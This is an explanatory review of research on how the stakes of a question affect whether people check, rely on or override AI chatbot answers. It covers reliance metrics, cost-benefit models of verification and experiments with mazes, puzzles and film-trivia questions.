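# How the stakes of a question shape human checking of AI answers

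## What counts as checking an AI answer, and what counts as stakes

People who ask an AI chatbot a question can accept the answer, check it, or ignore it. Suppose a man asks what year a film came out, and then whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood-pressure tablets. Both answers come in the same fluent prose, and either could be wrong. The wrong year would lose him a point in a quiz, but a wrong answer about the tablets could damage his health. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study whether people check AI answers more when a mistake would have worse consequences, and whether the extra checking catches errors.

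In an experiment close to this contrast, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a single chatbot exchange about caring for a snake plant, a school physics problem, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. People trusted the plant answer most and the drug answer least, although the gap was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. In a separate survey of 1,000 users, 38.9% named important or high-stakes subject matter as a reason for double-checking. Neither study measured actual checking, since the experiment collected ratings of a screenshot and the survey collected people's beliefs about their own habits. Most people also probably know less about drug doses than about plant care, so danger isn't the only difference between the two topics.

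### Checking, reliance and override

Checking, or verification, means doing something to test an AI answer, such as opening a source, redoing the work or ringing a pharmacist. A person relies on the AI when they let its answer determine their own, and overrides it when they give a different answer after seeing the AI's. People can do either with or without checking. The man with the tablets might read the leaflet, find that it agrees with the chatbot, and rely on the answer he has checked. He might also override the chatbot on a hunch, without checking anything.

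*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates doubt from checking, because a person can suspect an answer and use it anyway. It also separates attempted from successful checking, because a person can look something up and still miss the error. Nearly all the studies it reviews measured reliance, and few measured doubt or checking directly. None compared a riskier subject with a less risky one in the same design. Warren and colleagues did make that comparison, but they measured trust as the outcome.

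People can agree with an AI equally often but check its answers at different rates. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of them wrong, and logged whether people clicked the links in an answer or ran a web search. One group saw the plain answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score. The two groups agreed with the AI 67.4% and 66.9% of the time, and their final accuracy hardly differed. But the plain-answer group clicked links on 55.7% of questions, compared with 31.8% for the diagram group.

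Catching an error doesn't prove that someone checked more, either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but they were no more likely to check. Plausibly, they were better at judging whatever they looked at.

Direct records of checking are also incomplete. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, classified what users typed next after 368,644 chatbot answers that contained something checkable. In 28.7% of cases, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. The logs don't include clicks on sources or searches in another tab, so this figure misses a good deal of checking. It also includes replies such as "Are you sure?", which ask the same chatbot that made the claim. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) fills part of this gap with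 a user study that tracked how people used references. On every chatbot in the study, people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time, and they often agreed with an answer without viewing its references. Even a click doesn't show that the person read the page.

Checking also takes time and effort. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, note that people weigh these against the incentive to verify, and that some experimenters reproduce this trade-off, for example by adding a 30-second delay to every check. A study that makes checking effortless, or puts a search box next to the answer, may therefore find more checking than the same people would do at home.

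### Four things that go by the name of stakes

Stakes are what someone gains or loses by being right or wrong. Studies use the word for quite different things, and it matters a lot who gains or loses.

Payment is the easiest kind of stakes to create. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) paid participants a base fee of 5.83 euros plus 12 cents for each correct judgment. Participants made 16 judgments, so being careful could earn them at most an extra 1.92 euros.

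Experimenters can also describe a situation as serious. For example, a participant reads that a disease is life-threatening, but the disease is imaginary and no patient will suffer from a wrong diagnosis. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, combined such a description with a larger bonus, so any difference between the groups could come from the money, the description, or both.

Outside the laboratory, the consequences may fall on the person who asks, as with the man and his tablets, or on somebody else, such as a patient whose doctor consults an AI system. Often they fall on both. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Canadian child custody dispute in which a lawyer submitted citations that ChatGPT had fabricated. The client's case was at stake, and so was the lawyer's money, since the court ordered the lawyer to pay costs.

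Randomised studies can isolate the effect of stakes, but the stakes are mostly small, such as a bonus, or fictional, because experimenters cannot ethically expose people to harms such as a dangerous drug interaction. Studies of real consequences can cover serious stakes, but the effect of those stakes is harder to isolate because people who face serious questions differ in many other ways from those who face trivial ones.

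The stakes an experimenter assigns can also differ from the stakes a participant perceives, meaning how much the participant thinks or feels depends on the answer. Johnson asked both groups how important the task was, and the median rating was 5 out of 5 in each. The bonus and the story may not have changed how important the task felt, or the low-stakes group may already have taken it so seriously that the scale could not show a difference. Either way, assigning different stakes to two groups is weak evidence that they perceived different stakes.

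Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, make a similar distinction between perceived risk, the harm a person expects, and decision stakes, the objective consequences of a decision. In their survey of 192 people in German-speaking countries, 11% described adjusting their trust to the situation. One respondent would trust an answer completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% if it had to be correct. This respondent was describing trust, and a person could trust an answer less without ever opening a source to check it.

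### Answer, advice, answer

In most experiments on reliance, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used this sequence or a longer version of it. Schemmer and colleagues, for instance, had people judge whether a hotel review was genuine or fake, showed them the AI's answer, and let them revise their own.

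If a participant ends up agreeing with a correct AI, she may have recognised good advice or may have thought the same all along. Researchers need her first answer to tell which. But if she and the AI agreed from the start, her final answer doesn't show whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

Researchers draw four main measures from these records. Two of them need only the final answers:

- **Overreliance** is ending with a wrong answer in a case where the AI was wrong.
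- **Underreliance** is ending with a wrong answer in a case where the AI was right.

The other two, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced, use only cases where the first answer and the AI's answer differ and one of them is right:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** takes the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, and gives the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
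- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** takes the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, and gives the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each.

A hypothetical participant illustrates the measures. She judges 40 scans as healthy or diseased, with an AI that is right on 28 and wrong on 12, the split that Johnson used. On the 28 scans where the AI is right, her first answer is wrong on 10, and she switches to the AI's answer on 6 of those. On the 12 where the AI is wrong, her first answer is right on 9, and she keeps it on only 3 of those. She keeps her first answer on the remaining 21 scans.

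| Her first answer | AI's answer | Her final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 3 |

Her RAIR is 6/10, or 0.60, and her RSR is 3/9, or 0.33. She ends up wrong on 9 of the 12 cases where the AI was wrong, so her overreliance is 0.75. Her underreliance is 4/28, or 0.14.

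Her accuracy would have been almost the same if she had always ignored the AI's advice or always copied it. Alone she got 18 + 9 = 27 scans right. With the AI she got 24 + 3 = 27, because she corrected six mistakes by following its advice but also gave up six correct answers. If she had ignored the AI altogether, she would also have scored 27, with a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. If she had copied it every time, she would have scored 28, with a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0.

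Two studies can also report different rates of overreliance for the same behaviour if they define it differently. She made nine errors on the cases where the AI was wrong. In three of them, she had already made the error by herself and the AI confirmed it. In the other six, she gave up a correct answer. Johnson's measure counts all nine as overreliance, while Schemmer and colleagues count only the six.

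None of these numbers shows whether she checked anything. Before each switch, she may have re-examined the scan or simply deferred to the AI. Re-examining the scan would count as checking, since she would be redoing the work, but the table doesn't record whether she did. Researchers usually measure time spent instead, but a slow answer can result from indecision as easily as from careful checking.

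The design also suits some situations better than others. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's verdict has a first answer to keep or change. The man asking about ibuprofen probably doesn't have one, and without it RAIR and RSR are undefined. In his case, the important thing is whether he consults another source before he takes the pill.

### Two biases and three views

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without adequately seeking or weighing other evidence. It can produce overreliance, but overreliance can also occur without it, because a person may consult other evidence conscientiously and still get the answer wrong.

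Algorithm aversion is choosing a human over an algorithm known to perform better. Warren and colleagues link it to the finding that people quickly lose trust in an algorithm once they see it make mistakes. Someone who takes a pharmacist's advice about tablets over a chatbot's shows algorithm aversion only if the chatbot is known to give better advice.

There are three main views of how higher stakes affect the way people check AI answers. One is that people check when the benefit justifies the effort, so they check more as the consequences of a mistake become more serious. A more pessimistic view is that people still defer to AI when the stakes are higher. They may think longer about a serious question and still accept the AI's answer, even when it is wrong. The third view is that stakes change whom people trust, so for a serious question they turn to a human expert or their own judgment,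 whether or not they have tested the AI's answer.

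## The view that people check when checking pays

Checking every answer from a chatbot would use up much of the time the chatbot saves, so people have to choose which answers to check. On the view that people check when checking pays, they choose fairly sensibly. The man with the film question and the tablets, for example, would accept the chatbot's answer about the year but ring a pharmacist about the ibuprofen. He needn't calculate anything or even notice that he has made a choice.

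Economists have a general theory of such choices, which they call rational inattention. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, start from the fact that people can't take in all the information available to them but can choose what to attend to, and how closely. Attention has a price, and a person informs herself in whatever way maximises

expected benefit of the decision − k × information gained

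Here "information gained" is the expected reduction in her uncertainty, and k is the effort needed to gain one unit of it. If the benefit grows or k falls, her decisions follow the truth more closely.

In the simplest case, she chooses between two options that look equally good at first, and the right one is worth s more to her than the wrong one. Her chance of choosing correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−s/k)). If s equals k, she is right 73% of the time, and if s is three times k, 95% of the time. She still makes some mistakes at high stakes, because avoiding the last few would take more attention than it is worth. The theory also covers people who give little attention to political facts because they have little to lose personally by getting them wrong.

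### When to work out the answer oneself

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) applies similar reasoning to AI advice. In its model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or ignores it and solves the problem alone, which takes more effort. The model fixes the reward for a right answer at 1. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) represents the reward with a symbol instead, which makes it easier to see what happens as the stakes rise.

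In their version a right final answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and solving the problem takes effort worth λ. The AI is right with probability P_AI. The person, working alone, is right with probability P_H. The two options are then worth, on average:

- **Accept:** P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β, which simplifies to P_AI × (γ + β) − β.
- **Solve:** P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ, which simplifies to P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ.

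She accepts if accepting is worth at least as much as solving. The −β appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing what remains by γ + β gives the rule:

accept if P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The sum γ + β measures the stakes because it is the difference in value between being right and being wrong. Suppose she would be right 85% of the time alone, the AI is right 70% of the time, and the effort of solving the problem counts as a loss of 0.05. If the stakes are 0.10, the threshold is 0.85 − 0.05/0.10, or 0.35. The AI's accuracy is well above that, so she accepts its answer even though her own would be more reliable. If the stakes are 1.00, the threshold rises to 0.80 and she solves the problem herself. She switches at stakes of about 0.33, where the expected gain from her 15-point advantage in accuracy equals the loss from effort.

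A person who reasons perfectly and knows all the probabilities can still accept AI answers that are worse than her own. Holstein and colleagues conclude that some overreliance comes from people's incentives, not from any failure of reasoning.

In this model, higher stakes raise the threshold towards P_H but never above it, because λ/(γ + β) shrinks towards zero as γ + β grows. So if the AI is more accurate than the person, she should accept its answer however much depends on it. The man with the tablets probably knows less about drug interactions than the chatbot does, so if his only choices were to accept its answer or to work out the pharmacology himself, he should accept it.

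### When to check

He can also keep the chatbot's answer and check it. A small extension of the same reasoning shows when this is worthwhile, though it is only an illustration and nobody has tested it in this form.

Let p be the chance, as he sees it, that the answer is wrong, and L the loss if he acts on a wrong answer. Without a check he expects to lose p × L. If a check catches a share q of errors, it saves him p × q × L on average. If it costs him c in time and trouble, he should check when

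p × q × L > c

Suppose he thinks that the answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, that a check would catch 60% of errors, and that checking costs him the equivalent of £2. Checking pays if missing an error would lose him more than about £33. If he thinks the chance of an error is 1%, the loss has to exceed about £333. The table adds a weaker check, which catches 20% of errors.

| Believed chance of an error | Loss above which a £2 check pays, if it catches 60% of errors | The same, if it catches 20% of errors |
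|---|---|---|
| 10% | £33 | £100 |
| 1% | £333 | £1,000 |

Now suppose he could lose £200 and he doesn't check. He may still care about £200 as much as anyone, but believe that the chatbot is wrong only 1% of the time. If it is really wrong 10% of the time, he has skipped a check worth £12 to save £2 because he misjudged the error rate. Learning the true rate would lead him to check, but raising the stakes to £300 wouldn't.

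Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) give a more general version of this rule in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*. In their model, a worker who finds an error still has to redo the task, and may get it wrong. If redoing it costs d and succeeds with probability r, checking is worth p × q × (r × L − d) − c in the notation used here. With an 80% chance of success and a £5 cost of redoing the work, the threshold rises from £33 to about £48. In their model, when workers overestimate the AI's accuracy, more of them also hand over tasks they should have done themselves.

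Beliefs about the AI seem to depend on what people learn about particular kinds of error. Blanchard and colleagues report that a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how much people followed its diagnostic advice. But descriptions of where a system tends to fail did help people verify errors in three domains. The general warning may have had no effect because most people already know that chatbots make mistakes, and it gave them no information about the answer in front of them.

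Experience may not correct a mistaken belief either. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), people act on their beliefs about the AI, see the results, and revise those beliefs. But many wrong answers have no visible consequence. A wrong date in an essay may never be noticed unless somebody looks it up. Someone who rarely checks could therefore keep believing that the AI is nearly always right, and so continue to check rarely.

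The other two quantities, q and c, depend on the question. Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that an AI's explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. Serious questions are often harder to check. A person can look up a film's release year in seconds, but may have to wait at a pharmacy to check an answer about drug interactions. So a survey of everyday use might find no more checking on serious questions than on trivial ones, even if everybody followed the rule exactly.

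### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) provide the main experimental support for this view in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They asked paid online participants in the United States which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies. Participants practised with feedback on their answers, then worked through the main set of mazes without it.

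Vasconcelos and colleagues counted overreliance as accepting the AI's exit when that exit was wrong. A participant who rejected it and picked another wrong exit didn't count as overreliant. They didn't record whether people traced the path before answering, so their results measure only reliance. Overreliance could fall because people checked the AI's suggestion or because they ignored it and solved the maze themselves.

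The fourth of their five studies varied the stakes. All 114 participants worked on the hardest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. Each person earned $0.01 per correct maze in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other, in random order. Half saw only the AI's suggested exit, and the other half also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze.

People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze was worth $0.50 than when it was worth $0.01. The estimated difference was 0.93, with a 95% credible interval from 0.414 to 1.46, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure. Its size is harder to interpret because Vasconcelos and colleagues don't say what scale the estimate is on. It isn't a difference between two proportions, because that can't exceed 1 and some of their other estimates are well above 1. If the scale is log-odds, which is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, someone who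 accepted half of the wrong suggestions for a cent would accept about 28% of them for 50 cents. That would be a substantial drop, though it took a fiftyfold increase in pay.

In the same study, making errors easier to find by highlighting the path made more difference than making them more expensive. The estimate for highlighting was 2.47, with an interval from 1.72 to 3.36. The highlighted path of a wrong suggestion always went through a wall, so people could find the error by following the line.

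The other studies also fit the idea that the effort of checking affects whether people do it. With no explanation, overreliance was higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. It was also higher when the AI gave its path as written directions ("left, up, right…") than when it highlighted the path, presumably because written directions are tedious to follow. In an exploratory study, the highlighting turned blue where the path crossed a wall, which made the error hard to miss. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions. The group is small, but the result suggests that people don't follow an AI when they can plainly see it's wrong.

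In the last study, 76 people made a series of choices between working with the AI's suggestion alone for 100 credits and earning less to have an explanation as well. They gave up about 19 more credits (just under two cents) for highlighted paths than for written directions, which helped less. People were evidently willing to pay to make the work easier.

### How closely people follow the rule

These results show that people respond to costs and benefits, but not that they respond by the right amount. Several features of the bonus study may also have made participants look more sensitive to stakes than they would be elsewhere.

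One limitation is that every participant saw both bonuses. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose this design because people judge a gain against a reference point. A participant who has been earning 50 cents a maze can see that one cent is hardly worth the effort. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question at home has no such comparison and may not think about the stakes at all. A study that gave each person only one of the bonuses might well find a smaller effect.

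Going by the published procedure, the study also tested each person on only about four AI errors, in about 16 mazes. That is enough to estimate an average over 114 people, but it gives little evidence of how many individuals changed their behaviour.

Mazes are also unusual because people can see when a path is wrong. A chatbot's explanation is just more text, which may be as mistaken as the answer it supports. Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that explanations from AI advisors led people to ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on incorrect answers. Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues registered two studies of similar hypotheses in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The effects didn't appear to be large, and the researchers stopped both studies early without reporting the figures. They suggest that the task was too easy, since many participants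 said they had skimmed the longer passages for key words. That may be right, but reading a passage to answer a question is closer to ordinary chatbot use than solving a maze, and the expected pattern didn't clearly appear in those studies.

Economists have tested rational inattention in laboratory experiments on attention in general. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) found that in simple cases people adjust their attention to incentives as the theory requires. *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023) also found that people adjust, but not in the way the standard cost formula predicts. The 73% and 95% above come from that formula, so they illustrate the logic and are not a forecast.

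The result hardest to reconcile with this view comes from Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues. They varied how much people earned for accuracy and asked them how much they would pay to make the task easier. In every experiment, people offered more when accuracy earned them more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly judged what the help was worth to them. If the same is true of AI answers, people will check more as the stakes rise, but still too little when the stakes are high.

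The model by Holstein and colleagues also assumes that the person knows how likely she and the AI each are to be right on a particular question. In the model, the AI reports a confidence score that can be taken at face value. A chatbot that answers in fluent prose gives no such number, and people often misjudge their own accuracy too. In the maze studies, participants could at least learn from practice that the AI made mistakes. It was wrong on a fifth of the mazes, which gave them more reason to be careful than a more accurate AI would have.

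Losses may need different treatment from gains. The formula uses only the sum of γ and β, so missing a £100 prize is as bad as losing £100. Many people don't feel that way, and Vasconcelos and colleagues mention this as a reason their findings might not carry over to high-stakes decisions. Their participants could only miss out on a bonus, while the man with the tablets could lose his health. If people mind losses more than missed gains, real dangers might prompt more checking than a bonus of the same nominal size.

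Another difficulty is that the view can explain almost any result after the fact. If people check more at higher stakes, checking has become worthwhile. If they don't, the stakes may still have been below the threshold, checking may have taken too much effort, or people may have thought that the AI was nearly always right. These explanations are all reasonable, but a researcher can't rule any of them out without measuring p, q and c. In a stricter test, researchers would ask people how likely they think an error is, measure how much effort checking takes, and see whether people start to check at roughly the loss the rule predicts. The study that priced explanations in credits did part of this, but it measured only the effort.

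### When it is reasonable not to check

If effort counts as a loss, some overreliance is worthwhile. Suppose the person who is right 85% of the time when the AI is right 70% of the time answers 100 questions at stakes of 0.10. If she accepts every AI answer, she makes 30 errors instead of 15. She loses 1.50 from the 15 extra errors but saves 5.00 in effort, so she comes out 3.50 ahead. Her overreliance by the usual measure is 100%, because she followed the AI every time it was wrong.

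Whether she made a mistake depends on how her reliance on the AI is judged. Fok distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcome and by the strategy behind it. Her outcome on those 30 questions was bad. Accepting every answer was a poor strategy if only accuracy matters, but a sensible one if her time matters too. Holstein and colleagues think that workers may legitimately save effort at a modest loss of accuracy when little is at stake, but that accuracy should come first in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice.

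Huang and colleagues give a possible example of the same trade-off, taken from a set of chest X-ray readings. One clinician, working alone, got all 14 findings right in 17 of 38 cases. With the AI's output, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time per case. The difference of two cases could easily be chance, so the example only illustrates the trade-off. A hospital with a long queue of patients might accept two more misread scans to save that time, although a patient whose scan was one of them would not.

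Saving effort can also make decisions worse in less obvious ways. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who receives AI advice, decides what further information to gather, and then acts. They judge the decision separately from the effort behind it. In one example, a treatment greatly helps severely ill patients, slightly helps low-risk ones, and harms a third group. Without AI advice, a rational doctor would order tests before deciding. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip the tests and so make worse treatment decisions, on average, than without the advice. In their model, this can happen when there are three possible patient states, but not when there are only two, such as ill and healthy.

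They found a second problem in decisions that sort cases into four or more categories. There, AI advice can lead a rational person to stop investigating the distinctions that matter most and look into less important ones instead. The amount of checking can therefore be a poor guide to its value, even when the person checking is perfectly rational. These are mathematical results about ideal decision-makers, and they don't show how often real people do this.

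The case for saving effort is much weaker when somebody else bears the loss. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, and a false one would cost her client £2,000 but cost her only £20. With a 10% chance of error and a check that catches 60% of errors, checking is worth £1.20 to her and £120 to her client. If she values the effort of checking at £2 and thinks only of herself, she will skip the check, which is the right choice for her but leaves her client £120 worse off on average.

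Huang and colleagues model this conflict by giving the worker and the institution different gains and losses. In their main example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the institution counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a burden on itself. Workers who are good at spotting errors become more valuable with AI. Workers who are bad at it may hand the AI tasks that they used to do well, which leaves them better off but makes them less valuable to their employer. A more accurate AI can make this worse, because more of these workers then stop doing the tasks by hand.

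Penalties can shift part of the loss back to the person who decides whether to check. If a court would make the lawyer pay £500 towards the other side's costs, much as a court ordered the Canadian lawyer who cited fabricated cases to pay costs, the same check becomes worth about £31 to her and she should make it. She may also check without the threat of a penalty because she cares what happens to her client. The rule can include this by counting some of the client's loss as her own, but predicting her behaviour then requires knowing how much she cares, which is at least as hard to measure as her beliefs about the AI.

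## The view that deference to AI survives higher stakes

People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the harm of a mistake only if they suspect the answer could be wrong. Some psychologists think AI answers often remove that suspicion, because a chatbot replies at once in complete, confident sentences and the reader takes the question as settled. If so, raising the stakes may do little to increase checking, because many people never consider whether a check would be worthwhile.

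Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, such as by using a calculator for a sum. In their account, a fluent answer weakens the feeling of conflict or uncertainty that normally makes people stop and think. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw says that surrender can make reasoning faster and more accurate, but that it also ties people's decisions to the AI.

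### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave tested this with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but many people first think it costs 10p. Participants could open a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short justification.

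In the first study, 359 people did the puzzles in a laboratory, with no bonus for accuracy. Those without the chatbot got 45.8% right, while those with it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. People with access opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Access also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

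The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot led people astray. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and Shaw and Nave didn't record first answers. Someone who would have said 10p anyway is counted as having surrendered if the chatbot also said 10p. Comparing the groups gives a better estimate. The faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles. People opened it on 52.8% of those puzzles, so if it affected accuracy only when they opened it, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points in those cases. That is a large effect, but about a third of what the 79.8% figure suggests.

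In the second study, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit hardly changed how often people followed wrong answers (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without it). But when Shaw and Nave pooled all three studies, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and then solved the puzzle themselves in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less than usual.

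The third study, with 450 people recruited online, raised the stakes for one group. Its members earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other group got no bonus or feedback. Everyone also did one puzzle without the chatbot, at a random point in the series.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
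| Overrode the chatbot when it was wrong* | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right* | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Answered correctly with no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

*Only puzzles on which the person opened the chatbot.

People with the bonus and feedback overrode wrong answers twice as often, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers they saw. Overreliance fell from 69.3% to 54.5%.

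Accuracy without the chatbot rose even more. People did 11.7 points worse with a faulty chatbot than with none in the group with no bonus or feedback, and 18.7 points worse in the group with both. Each person did only one puzzle unaided, so the larger gap could easily be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the gap closed. The bonus and feedback made people better at the puzzles, but a wrong answer from the chatbot still lowered their accuracy by about as much as in the group without either. This is the most persuasive result in the three studies for the view that deference survives higher stakes.

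Another result in the same table fits the view less well. People followed the chatbot's right answers slightly more often, even as they rejected more of its wrong ones. If they had only lost trust in the chatbot, they would have rejected more of both. So they must have been judging individual answers, presumably by working through some of the puzzles. That would count as checking, although Shaw and Nave recorded only whether people opened the chatbot and what they answered.

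### Money or feedback

Because the study combined the bonus with the feedback, it can't show which changed people's behaviour. The two could work differently, since a bonus makes an error more expensive, whereas feedback shows people that they and the chatbot have been making errors.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback but not pay. In one experiment, students discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot. With some students, it argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against the student's correct answer, in which students were on average 95% confident. It talked 48% of students out of the right answer if they had received no feedback, but only 21% if they had learned the correct answer after each conversation.

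Feedback alone can therefore cut deference by more than half. Without feedback, the chatbot's bad record made no clear difference, since a chatbot that had been right four times in a row persuaded 38% of participants. The chatbot had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, so these rates may not apply to an ordinary assistant. They still suggest that feedback, rather than the 20 cents, may account for much of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's third study. Outside the laboratory, people usually get feedback later or not at all.

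### Saying "I don't know"

Most experiments on AI advice require participants to give an answer, but in everyday life people can decline to. The man with the tablets could decide that he doesn't know whether the combination is safe, and leave the ibuprofen in the cupboard. Psychologists call this judgment suspension. A person who suspends judgment after seeing an AI's answer hasn't deferred to it, though they haven't checked it either.

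*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured suspension of judgement in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent an answer. In four experiments, participants saw stored replies from this model. Only two of the 18 replies contained an answer the marking key would accept, so a person who always copied the AI would be right about 11% of the time.

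In the first two experiments, nobody earned anything for accuracy. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one experiment and 44% in the other, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could ask the AI. A wrong answer was penalized no more than a blank, so people had little reason to skip a question once they had an answer to type.

The other three experiments, Studies 2 to 4, added stakes for half of the participants, who earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer, so answering was worthwhile only if a person was more than 50% likely to be right. In Studies 2 and 3 people chose whether to ask the AI, and in Study 4 its answer appeared automatically beside every question.

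| Study | AI | Stakes | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | AI requests (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | None | 17% | 28% | 55% | – |
| 2 | No | ±$0.10 | 21% | 33% | 46% | – |
| 2 | Yes | None | 1% | 10% | 89% | 5.44 |
| 2 | Yes | ±$0.10 | 2% | 17% | 81% | 4.93 |
| 3 | No | None | 32% | 28% | 41% | – |
| 3 | No | ±$0.10 | 41% | 27% | 32% | – |
| 3 | Yes | None | 2% | 11% | 88% | 5.27 |
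| 3 | Yes | ±$0.10 | 8% | 16% | 76% | 4.53 |
| 4 | No | None | 35% | 27% | 38% | – |
| 4 | No | ±$0.10 | 39% | 27% | 34% | – |
| 4 | Yes | None | 1% | 7% | 92% | Automatic |
| 4 | Yes | ±$0.10 | 7% | 14% | 79% | Automatic |

Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

When AI was available and nothing was at stake, people were right about as often as if they had copied the AI every time. Stakes made them ask for its advice less and answer correctly more often, but had only a small effect on how often they declined to answer. In Study 3, stakes raised the share of questions people declined from 2% to 8% when AI was available. People with the same stakes and no AI declined 41%.

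Under the payment rule, people without AI in Study 3 would have lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions. People with AI would have lost about 36 cents, a large amount by the standards of the experiment. Anyone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing.

In Studies 2 and 3, some of the gain in right answers may have come from people who didn't ask the AI. That can't explain Study 4, where everybody saw the AI's answer and higher stakes still doubled the share of right answers, from 7% to 14%. People must have overridden wrong answers they had seen. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants looked anything up first. If higher stakes had led people to search online, those without AI should also have improved, but in Studies 3 and 4 they didn't. This is only weak evidence that people didn't search, since a dubious AI answer may prompt a search that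 the question alone wouldn't.

Reminding people of the stakes seems to have helped, though the evidence is not clear-cut. In Study 2, participants read the payment rule once, at the start, and stakes had no clear effect on suspension. In Study 3, a reminder appeared with every question, and stakes raised suspension by 9 points without AI and 6 points with it. But Study 3 also left out a confidence rating that participants in Study 2 had given after every question. This change may have had its own effect, because suspension was also much higher in Study 3 among people with no AI and no stakes, who saw no reminders (32%, up from 17%).

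Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that higher stakes would raise suspension less when AI was available. This goes further than claiming that AI makes people defer, because it implies that AI also makes them less responsive to the stakes. The prediction failed in all three studies. In Study 3, the effect of stakes was 2.8 points smaller with AI than without it, a difference well within the range of chance. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in the predicted direction. In relative terms, though, stakes made more difference with AI, because suspension rose more than fourfold with it and by about a quarter without it. AI access greatly reduced suspension whatever the stakes, but the studies give no good evidence that it stopped stakes from having an effect.

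### The cost-benefit reply

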